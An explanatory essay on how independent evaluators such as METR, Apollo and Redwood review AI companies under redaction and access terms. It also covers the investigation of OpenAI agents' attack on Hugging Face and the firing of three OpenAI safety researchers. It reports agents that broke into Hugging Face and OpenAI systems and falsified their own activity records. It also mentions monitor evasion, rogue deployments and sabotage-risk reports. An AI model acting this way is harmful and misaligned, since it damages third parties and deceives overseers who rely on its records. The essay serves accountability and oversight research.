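METR had worked this way with Anthropic before the disputes of autumn 2026. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR (2025) read both redacted and unredacted drafts and could comment publicly on what Anthropic removed. METR (2026) assessed the redactions again when it reviewed the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each approved which of their non-public evidence could appear in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, but METR wrote that the companies "had no editorial control".

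Later agreements also separate the evaluator's conclusions from the evidence behind them. In the bookkeeping case, the conclusion might be that the model sometimes falsifies accounts, and the evidence would include how often it did so, 60 tasks in 1,000. A customer deciding whether to keep using the model needs that rate. If the company removed it, the evaluator could still publish her conclusion, but readers would have to take her word for how serious the problem was.

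The right to describe a redaction makes up for some of this loss. If an evaluator writes that the developer removed two figures her conclusion depends on, readers learn that the figures exist. According to the economists' models of disclosure, this gives the developer more reason to release them, unless it worries more about competitors seeing the figures than about readers becoming suspicious.

### The negotiations of September and October 2026

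On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. He said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A few days later OpenAI set out its own principles, which said assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported that the principles called for companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also reported that assessors should control their findings, while companies could protect sensitive information. The principles did not specify who would decide what was sensitive.

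Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October because they feared that trade secrets would leak. One of the two said the parties had also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would address a real risk of leaks, but it would also stop the same person from comparing two companies' safety practices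 at first hand. Employees might also speak less frankly to evaluators if a colleague were watching.

Neither company denied the whole report. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. Such approval is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control". According to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

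OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But the contract excerpts it had published eleven months earlier required written approval of every publication, and in 2026 METR described a similar requirement in the notice on its GPT-5.6 Sol report. OpenAI may have meant to change its terms, but it presented the new ones as its standard practice.

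In a proposal published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. A right to timely publication would have closed one of the gaps in OpenAI's 2025 clause, under which an evaluator could wait indefinitely for an answer.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

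Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR was so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch article. With the details that Reuters reported, the tiers look like this:

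| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrow investigation | More information | Close to an employee's |
| Anthropic's approval | Required | Not required | Not required |
| What Anthropic can redact | Anything, in effect, since it can refuse approval | Similar to the third tier | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
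| Right to contest redactions | None announced | Yes, in public | Yes, in public, without revealing what Anthropic removed |
| Who is in it | SecureBio | Nobody named | METR |

Anthropic had earlier named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic described its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty probably started with few rights to publish.

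SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. SecureBio therefore has to write about Anthropic while Anthropic is deciding whether to grant them. Anthropic says it gives new reviewers less access and narrower rights because they need time to learn how its models operate. This is a good reason for Anthropic to read their drafts and point out mistakes, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be able to stop them from publishing.

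Reuters describes the three categories in the table as material METR can't see, while UA.News says Anthropic can remove such material from a report. Both may be true, since METR's staff could come across a design secret in a meeting and Anthropic could then remove it from the report. The category of legally privileged material deserves the closest attention. In the United States, an internal investigation run by a company's lawyers can be privileged, so a company could keep an embarrassing investigation away from evaluators by putting lawyers in charge of it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but the accounts of Meta's legal reviewers give some reason to worry about it at any company.

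Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company wouldn't be able to silence the evaluators. That is fair with regard to METR's conclusions, but METR has also done public work with Anthropic under other terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work was separate from the embedded programme, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator can have broad publication rights for one project and narrow ones for another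 at the same company, so readers need to know which applied.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to the September White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo published the most detailed terms, which are quoted at length in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, a team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and will publish two reports.

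OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better for the public than the approval clause of 2025, but the ban on redacting unfavourable findings for that reason alone will be hard to enforce. Apollo would have to prove OpenAI's motive, and an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model nearly always contains something confidential. A closed list of categories that may be redacted is easier to check if the developer keeps it short, because an outsider only has to decide whether the removed passage belongs to one of them.

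Apollo's access depends on similar judgements. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that it covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and that OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Under a further clause, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that three earlier tests also turned up altered ledgers, but that nobody kept the results. She may have misremembered, and OpenAI has a fair interest in not seeing her recollection published as fact. But if there are no records, Apollo can't confirm what she said without OpenAI's help.

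She may also find it hard to speak to Apollo at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved a list of employees for these conversations. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who isn't on the list and has a complaint about her managers would therefore have to let the company know she wanted to talk. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The private interviews METR proposed would have protected her better.

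The other three agreements also have narrow terms:

- METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, and can't share results about internal-only models with the public. Outsiders can't test those models themselves.
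- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised the assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. OpenAI said that embedded assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak has a dispute with the company, but the published terms support him, because they let assessors talk only to approved employees, for a few weeks, about questions OpenAI had chosen.

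### Is it enough to have no veto?

An evaluator with complete control over her report may still soften it, because she needs the developer to give her access again. Suppose she expects to make ten useful findings next year if she keeps her access, but publishing this year's worst finding bluntly would raise the chance of losing it from 10% to 40%. She would then make three fewer findings on average (0.3 × 10). She could decide in good conscience to soften her wording for the sake of those three findings, and her readers would not know she had done so.

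METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, admitted to a similar concern when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They worried that their report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters, they said that this risk had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. To their credit, they told readers this, and they stood by their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, described the same pressure on evaluators in general: "they know that it comes at a cost". The ban on retaliation that the open letter demanded would help if a developer cut off an evaluator mid-project. It would help less when the contract ran out, because the developer could hire someone else.

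Payment adds to this dependence. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation that never depends on their results, but an evaluator who wants another contract still has a reason to please the company. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access and tokens, which are in effect free use of their models. Anthropic's October announcement said that evaluators need independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture for evaluation. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two firms each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system of funding. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would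 be better. A pooled fund would help most if it also chose the evaluators, because a developer could then not replace one it disliked.

A company can also keep control of the data. Academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had an agreement that Meta wouldn't block papers because of their findings, but Meta's staff held the raw data and ran the analyses. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project, thought the research was rigorous but wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the academics had "independence by permission". They could only ask about things they knew Meta could measure, and Meta's employees knew far more than they did about what could be measured.

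Anthropic ran a similar arrangement in 2026, described in Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions about a separate sample of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic had Claude answer the questions for every conversation, grouped the answers and gave the researchers totals and short descriptions, without showing them any transcripts. It could review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. The researchers were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Anthropic also released the aggregate results it had given them, so other people can check their calculations.

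Privacy is a strong reason not to let outsiders read people's conversations, and the researchers had more say than they would have had over a company's own report. But they couldn't check whether Claude had classified the conversations correctly. Stanford found that 56% of conversations with an actionable task involved consequential or high-stakes work. If Claude misclassified 5% of the conversations in each group, a true figure of 56% would be measured as about 55%, a very small difference.

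The same error rate would make a count of something rare far too high. If a user acted on dangerous advice in 1% of the 250,000 conversations, or 2,500, Claude would find 2,375 of those and wrongly add 12,375 others, so about five in six of the reported cases would be false. A researcher who read 100 of the reported cases would notice the problem within an afternoon.

Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. It may well have been right, but Oxford's researchers had no conversations to compare with the descriptions. METR's sample came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic could ask some users for further permission to let researchers read a few hundred of their conversations on its premises and count Claude's mistakes themselves.

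## What was left out of outside reviews in 2025 and 2026

Finished outside reviews show how companies use their contractual rights to remove material, as long as the reviewers are free to say. METR's reviews are the most useful to compare because METR usually describes its terms and worked with four of the largest developers between August 2025 and November 2026. They may make outside review look freer than it is, since evaluators under stricter terms may be unable to disclose them.

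### The GPT-5 evaluation

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in an online discussion. METR had taken out some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, some background to an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August, and details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist".

The checklist is probably the most important omission. It contains assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm because METR can't easily test them itself, such as that nobody trained the model to hide an ability. The exact wording of the developer's answer matters. "We did not train the model to hide its abilities" would be a stronger assurance than "we are not aware of any such training", and a reader who sees only a summary can't tell how firm the assurance was.

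Sato said that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public document that METR didn't intend as formal oversight. His defence is fair, but it also means that it would be wrong to cite the evaluation as an audit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

With Anthropic, METR mostly reviewed arguments that the company had already written. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was very little risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy, so it chose the subject. METR commented on the reasoning and on what Anthropic had cut from the public version.

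In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers judged the cuts by four criteria, which they used again in 2026:

- **Scope:** what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** do the reviewers agree with the reasons it gave?
- **Balance:** do its legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality:** does the removed text bear on any point where METR disagrees with the report?

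Under the last criterion, a redaction isn't material if the removed passage supports a claim that METR accepts, even though a reader would need the passage to check that claim.

In 2025 Anthropic cut technical details of how it filters data, trains models and measures the differences between them. It marked each cut where it occurred, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete. METR thought the cuts were reasonable but asked for a summary of one that explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. The final version then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing.

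Anthropic also had to complete METR's assurance checklist, but the answers remained unpublished. One question was how far training might have affected the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning, which is less useful to anyone monitoring it. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

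METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had done only one interview when it published. That employee's account matched the checklist. If one in five employees had known of a misleading answer, a single interview would have had only a 20% chance of reaching an employee who knew.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR pointed out that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security. METR thought publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk,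 but that part of one passage could have been public with little downside.

Readers probably lost more through private correspondence, which METR did not assess in this way. METR had questions about more than two dozen points, and Anthropic's answers led it to withdraw or soften several criticisms. For example, Opus 4.6 refused AI safety research tasks less often than earlier models, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained privately, and METR dropped the point, labeling it as resolved through correspondence. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but they can't judge it for themselves.

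The correspondence didn't always help Anthropic. The company told the reviewers that its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a side task had methodological problems, so the model was probably less capable of this than the company had reported. METR published this and said it now thought other experiments in the report were a little more likely to contain undetected errors.

Anthropic could redact or veto the Opus 4.6 review, and METR hoped to remove the veto from future agreements. Anthropic used these powers lightly. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. METR was also free to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed a veto and asked what had happened to the review.

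METR (2026) published separate reviews of two drafts of the Opus 4.6 report, from 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic revised the report in between, partly in response to the first review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor criticisms. Someone who read only the second review would not learn how good the report was when Anthropic first thought it ready to send. Showing drafts to reviewers can help any company improve its report, which is good, but it makes a later review poor evidence of how well the company assesses risk by itself.

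In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic risk report, on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk from current models was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore have been misleading. METR again published reviews of the original and updated versions, and recommended the original to readers.

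METR's *Updates* (2026) include two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November. The second again dealt with automated research, and came out on the same day as METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The five cuts in the earlier Opus 4.6 report had barely influenced METR's conclusions. Anthropic may not have become more secretive between the two reports, because the speed of its research is what competitors would most like to know. But that speed is also important to the public, so redactions are likely to matter most on the questions for which readers most need evidence.

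### The Frontier Risk Report and silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whole companies rather than one company's argument about one model. It assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones.

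METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one using the non-public information that the companies had cleared. The companies had no veto over the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR told supporters in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the depth of access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It described in a footnote several concessions it had made to get these terms.

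The most unusual term, silent exit, let a company leave the project for any reason without METR announcing it, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of any of its non-public information. A company could therefore have read METR's private report about it and then withdrawn.

Readers can't tell whether any company left METR's project. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of AI companies have a serious problem, that one in five of them joins such a project, and that a company leaves if METR finds a serious problem. Of 100 companies, 80 never join and 6 leave, so 86 are missing from the report. Thirty of those 86 have a serious problem, so a company's absence raises the probability that it has one only from 30% to about 35%. If METR announced departures, readers would know that all six companies that left had a serious problem. In reality, some companies would leave for innocent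 reasons, such as a lack of staff time, and leaving silently protects them from unfair suspicion.

The companies that stayed also look better than they should. In this example, the public report would contain no serious problems, however many METR had found. The real report did contain a worrying conclusion about all four companies, so they evidently didn't leave as soon as they got bad news. The option to leave silently may also have persuaded them to join. But it also means we can't safely use the findings to draw conclusions about companies outside the report, or to judge how bad a finding would have to be before a company left.

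The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the text does not indicate these removals. In Anthropic's 2025 report, by contrast, readers could see how many redactions there were.

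Anonymising a finding protects the company that had the problem at the expense of the others. If METR writes that an agent at one of the four companies evaded its monitors, a reader with no other information has to suspect each company equally, so three of them get blame they don't deserve. The company with the problem also has less reason to fix it than if customers knew its name.

METR said it had a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful writer would cut such a claim, but METR's footnote mentions only criticism, so it is unclear whether METR was equally strict with weakly supported praise. If it dropped five weak criticisms and kept five equally weak compliments,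 the report would be too favorable to the companies, even though METR could defend every omission.

METR also tried to avoid inviting salient comparisons of the companies' safety or their models' capabilities. Readers may infer something about the industry from the report, but it isn't evidence that the four companies were about equally safe. If three had good monitoring and the fourth had almost none, a customer choosing between them would want to know which one had almost none. But few companies would volunteer for a project that might rank them last, so METR may have had to choose between a report without rankings and no report.

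### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in detail. The three investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

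OpenAI set the dates the outside investigators could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions on a list for such investigations that METR had published on 28 July, the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was useful, but the answer could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

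Wijk and colleagues could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents might have done something worse. Their review also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to prevent another incident, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

The investigators had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice. Their evidence consisted mainly of the agents' messages to each other and of transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and reasoning:

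| Visit | What the investigators had | What they could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first and about 285 by the end; the full set of messages came late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the agents' relevant activity | Much more about the agents' reasoning, but important events might be missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board | A fairly complete account of the period in scope |

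On 3 August, Wijk and colleagues proposed that OpenAI share a broader set of data. OpenAI said that collecting it would take too long, and chose to proceed with the data already at hand as long as the report described the gaps. After the second visit, the investigators estimated that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI confirmed this with a larger sample, then provided most of the data they had wanted. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. This became one of the report's main findings, and the public would have missed it if the investigation had ended after two days as planned.

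Even with this data, the investigators couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. They also had too little time to read the transcripts, which often ran to millions of words or word fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues warned that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

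OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model, along with some figures. The private version of the report had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They left one passage out because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. Readers who saw the original words might have interpreted them differently.

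OpenAI sent several rounds of comments between 2 and 24 August. In response to the comments that weren't about redactions, the investigators corrected the report and edited its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Some of this feedback probably made the report more accurate, but the edits are harder to evaluate than the redactions because readers can't see which sentences changed or what the original wording was.

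OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators hadn't seen it in advance and had no mandate to check its claims.

Critics thought the investigating team was much too small and the scope too narrow for an incident this serious. Some argued that no other industry would call an investigation independent if the company being investigated could edit the report, and that OpenAI was getting credit for openness without facing real scrutiny. Others said the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they couldn't get the records from the period when the agents began to cooperate.

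Wijk and colleagues thought it was valuable that OpenAI had brought in outsiders during its own investigation, and said OpenAI's staff had been forthcoming. At their request, OpenAI gave them one transcript from the earliest records, dated 26 June. For the days between then and 6 July, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical step.

If the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of its own failure. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and the messages between agents that its staff had already shown at a conference. The 91-page outside report quoted many such messages. It also corrected a common belief about the attack by showing that the agents were mainly trying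 to find out how the test was scored and already had a way to produce the answers. The outside report was worth publishing even on OpenAI's terms, but the critics are right about the word "independent", because the investigators' analysis was more independent than the conditions under which they published it.

### What a redaction summary statement certifies

The Hugging Face report and the Frontier Risk Report both open with a "redaction summary statement", a sentence in which the reviewers say how much the redactions matter. In the Hugging Face report, the reviewers state that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. If the reviewers and a company had been unable to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the reviewers would have had to qualify the statement, much as an auditor qualifies an opinion on a company's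 accounts.

METR's assurances to readers have changed along with its terms:

| Review | What the company could do to the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review it before publication | Redactions didn't affect the conclusions or tone |
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Review it before publication | Anthropic changed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review |
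| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redact or veto it | No major conclusion depended on the one point that METR reworded |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information | No important redactions beyond those noted |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | Redact non-public information | No important redactions beyond those noted, but edits to tone and emphasis after OpenAI's feedback |

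A redaction summary statement is useful because the people who sign it have seen the removed text and put their reputations behind the statement. A company that insists on hiding something important risks a qualified statement on the first page, so it has a reason to agree to a description of what was removed.

However, the statement covers only what the company removed from the reviewers' text, not evidence the reviewers never received. After their second visit to OpenAI, the investigators had transcripts of about 30% of the relevant activity. They could have truthfully signed the same statement then, because OpenAI hadn't provided the other 70%, which doesn't count as a redaction. Their draft described this gap in a separate passage on the limits of their data, so readers need both that passage and the statement to know how much is missing.

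What counts as "important to our conclusions" also depends on how much the reviewers conclude. The more cautious their conclusions are, the more a company can remove without affecting them. In the bookkeeping case, an evaluator who concluded only that the model sometimes falsifies accounts could honestly say that her conclusion didn't depend on how often it does so, even if customers needed to know.

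The statement also leaves out how many redactions there were and what the reviewers decided not to write. METR could add a count of redactions by category with almost no downside for the companies. Criticisms the reviewers left out themselves are harder to report, because the company didn't remove them.

### When evaluators censor themselves

In both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledged the pressure to stay welcome with companies. This pressure can lead an evaluator to leave out a criticism before the company sees a draft. Readers can allow for this by giving more weight to what an evaluator criticises than to what she doesn't mention.

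Suppose half of all companies have a certain minor fault, and an evaluator who always notices it reports it only 60% of the time. Every company she reports has the fault, but so do about 29% of those she doesn't report (20 of the 70 in every 100 companies). If she always reported the fault, that figure would be zero.

A reader commented on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is probably true most of the time. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates, but it can't buy access to a company's internal models. OpenAI kept control of the dates and the redactions even in an agreement it reached eight days after admitting responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. METR's bargaining position should be strongest after a public scandal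 like that, when a company badly needs an outsider to vouch for its account.

It would be a mistake to trust METR less than evaluators who have never mentioned such pressure, since those evaluators may face more of it or have contracts that forbid them to discuss it. If readers trust evaluators less for disclosing pressure, evaluators will learn to leave out the footnotes as well.

METR's private reports offer a possible check. A regulator or another trusted outsider could compare the private and public versions of a review and report how much the substance and tone had changed, without revealing any secrets. In the Hugging Face case, the outsider could have seen the missing quotations and the wording before OpenAI's feedback. But the comparison wouldn't show criticism that the investigators had also left out of the private version, so the outsider would need to interview them too, and perhaps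 read their notes.

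## Employees who share findings without permission

An evaluator often learns that a company's files are incomplete only when an employee tells her. Employees also know of findings that no evaluator has asked about, and some want to share them with a regulator, a journalist or an outside researcher. Employees who do so can lose their jobs or their shares, and the law protects them less than they might expect.

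### What an employee risks

Suppose one of the four researchers in the bookkeeping case tells a friend at an evaluation group that the model altered its accounts in 60 of 1,000 tasks. She has probably broken her confidentiality agreement, since these agreements usually cover anything non-public that an employee learns at work. Her employer might also accuse her of revealing a trade secret. In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that lets its staff chat about its designs may later struggle to convince a court that it took such steps, so it has a legal reason to be strict even about small breaches.

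Company policies also restrict which devices and channels employees can use. An employee who sends a message through an app the company hasn't approved breaks a rule even if the message is harmless.

AI companies also pay staff partly in shares, which can give the companies power over former employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Such a promise is broader than a confidentiality agreement because it also forbids criticism based on public facts. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

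In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other people who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", objecting that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal yet.

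### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, soon identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI's spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams.

All three had worked on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable. Many current models write out their steps on an internal scratchpad, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's researchers read these scratchpads to work out what its agents had done during the attack on Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged companies to keep these scratchpads readable, and Wang was a co-author.

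In the summer of 2026, according to the Journal's longer account (reprinted in Hindustan Times), people at several AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which Greenblatt took part.

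On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

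The two sides describe the reasons very differently:

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The reasons were a pretext to punish them for speaking up or working with outsiders |
| What was wrong with their outside contacts? | The violations went beyond work with an evaluator | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had removed sensitive details |
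| Does the use of Signal matter? | OpenAI hadn't approved it, but it wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice |
| What about the executive's email? | Wang's access wasn't itself the problem | Wang had asked OpenAI to remove the access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Where is the written explanation? | OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private | They never received one |

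Nobody disputes that Korbak's work included talking to METR, or that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, whether any of it left the company, or who spoke to The Information. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with outsiders. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) prints OpenAI's full statement, which mentions a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described but gives no details.

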